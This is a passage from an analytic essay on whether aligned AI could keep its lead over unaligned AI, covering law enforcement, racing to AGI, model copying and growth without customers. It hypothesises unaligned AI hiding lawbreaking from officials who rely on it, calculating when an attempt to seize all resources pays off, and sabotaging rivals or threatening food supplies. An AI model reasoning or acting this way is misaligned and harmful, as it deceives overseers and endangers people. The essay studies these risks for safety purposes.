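Weakening the state is a greater danger, and it becomes easier as governments rely more on AI. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a future in which AI systems write most code, run most investment firms, handle complicated lawsuits and would fight any war. People in these areas depend on other AI systems to explain what is happening and advise them. If those systems were also unaligned, officials might never learn that anyone had broken the law, just as they might never learn that a tannery was dumping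 waste if the tannery employed every river inspector.

Punishment may also deter an AI less than it deters a company. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1 percent of the world's resources and values each additional 1 percent equally. If it obeys the law, it keeps its 1 percent. If it tries to seize everything, it ends up with either everything or nothing. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1 percent, though an AI that disliked risk would need better odds. An AI that held 10 percent would need a chance above 10 percent, so AIs with fewer resources would accept worse odds. A Chinese manufacturer that evades taxes doesn't face this choice, because it couldn't take over the tax office however much profit it hid.

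### How people with aligned AI could enforce the law

A good reply to this is that if people with aligned AI begin with most of the world's resources and control its governments, they can police unaligned AI as well as compete with it.

Thieves have a cost advantage over honest shopkeepers because they pay nothing for their stock. Yet thieves don't run most shops, because almost everyone else supports a police force that makes large-scale theft difficult. Honest people only need to outnumber thieves and cooperate, even if thieves are better at acquiring goods.

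In the strategy-stealing example, the unaligned AI doubled its resources every year, while the 99 human groups increased theirs by only 90 percent a year and so eventually lost their lead.

Now suppose the humans spend 1 percent of their resources each year on enforcement, which destroys or confiscates 10 percent of the AI's resources. The humans' resources then grow by 88 percent a year and the AI's by 80 percent, so the humans' lead widens even though they still pay the tax. Destroying or confiscating 6 percent would be enough to keep their lead steady. These numbers are invented, but in the first year the enforcement budget would be about as large as everything the AI owned. Aligned AI might therefore bear a substantial tax indefinitely, as long as people used their early advantage.

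This reply mainly requires that most of the powerful AI systems be aligned when unaligned ones appear. People could own 99 percent of the world's computers and still control very little if the software running on them were unaligned. But the alignment tax may lead developers to skip alignment, and if most have already done so, enforcement can't rescue aligned AI. The reply works best against a few reckless developers or a stolen model, and worst if the whole industry makes the same mistake.

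People would also have to identify unaligned systems and act before those systems became strong enough to resist. The AI systems that helped them do this would have to be aligned. It would be safer to use helper systems from more than one developer, since a single hidden flaw could disable all the systems from one developer at once.

Finally, the 99 groups would have to cooperate. Some might protect an unaligned AI because it made them money, as importers might keep buying illegal timber because it is cheap. Brazil's government had legal authority over the land around its National Forests, but the simulation suggests that this authority would do little for law-abiding companies unless the government enforced it. Unaligned AI could grow in a single country that refused to enforce the rules, although other countries could cut off that country's supply of chips or threaten it in other ways.

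### Rewards for being first

A company that releases a product a year late usually loses some sales but can try again. Some people expect the first developer of AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. If they are right, a developer delayed by alignment work could end up under a rival's control, with no chance to recover.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who favor a race to AGI. Their reasoning has the same structure as the example of East and West, in that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. New England's mills had decades to respond to their southern rivals, but a country that fell behind in the race might have no second chance, which weakens the hopeful argument.

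The size of this effect depends on whether a lead would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They also argue that racing is a worse choice than its supporters think, because it makes catastrophe more likely and encourages other countries to race. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that quickly, a developer that spends an extra six months on safety can catch up. But those figures date from 2025, and a lead might last longer once AI systems can do most of the work of improving themselves.

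### Copying and relocation

A factory takes years to build, but someone with a copy of an AI model can start running it elsewhere as soon as they have suitable computers. American exports of used batteries took almost six years to quadruple, whereas customers could switch to a foreign AI model in days. Developers facing an alignment tax in one country could therefore lose business faster than most manufacturers do under pollution rules.

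Like cement production, training the most powerful models is hard to relocate, because it requires huge data centers that are expensive to build and hard to hide. A government could inspect these data centers. Rules that apply during training may therefore be easier to enforce than rules that apply after someone has copied the finished model.

Copying can also help aligned AI. An alignment method with a low alignment tax can spread as quickly as a stolen model, while a tannery that learns of a cleaner process may still have to buy new tanks. Overall, the ease of copying AI probably weakens the hopeful argument, because a reckless developer can copy a careful rival's abilities without its safeguards. It would strengthen the argument if alignment taxes fell enough that developers wanted to copy the safeguards too.

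### Attacks on rivals

The survival condition assumes that rivals can hurt a firm only by changing the price it can charge. An unaligned AI might also steal a rival's models, sabotage its data centers or manipulate its staff. An aligned system could then lose even if its costs were low enough to compete.

Aligned systems could defend themselves, but they couldn't copy some attacks. An unaligned AI that didn't need food or clean air could threaten to destroy the crops that people depend on. The 99 human groups couldn't make an equally frightening threat in return, because they would starve and the AI wouldn't. This breaks the symmetry behind strategy-stealing even if the alignment tax is zero, so it counts against the hopeful argument. Ordinary firms provide almost no evidence about such attacks, because the police usually prevent them.

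### Competition without paying customers

AI developers have customers today, but an AI system that already controlled factories and computers could expand without selling anything to people. Aligned AI would then no longer benefit from customers who pay extra for a standard, as Fair Trade coffee does, and unaligned AI would lose a commercial reason to behave well.

However, customers can also make a small cost ruinous to a firm by leaving for rivals that sell an identical product. An aligned system that used its own resources to grow would have no buyers to lose. If the alignment tax reduced the human groups' growth from 100 percent a year to 99 percent, their 99-to-1 lead over the unaligned AI would last for about 900 years, even without enforcement. A small alignment tax is therefore less dangerous to such a system than the same cost would be to a firm in a competitive market, but a large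 tax would still erode the lead within decades.
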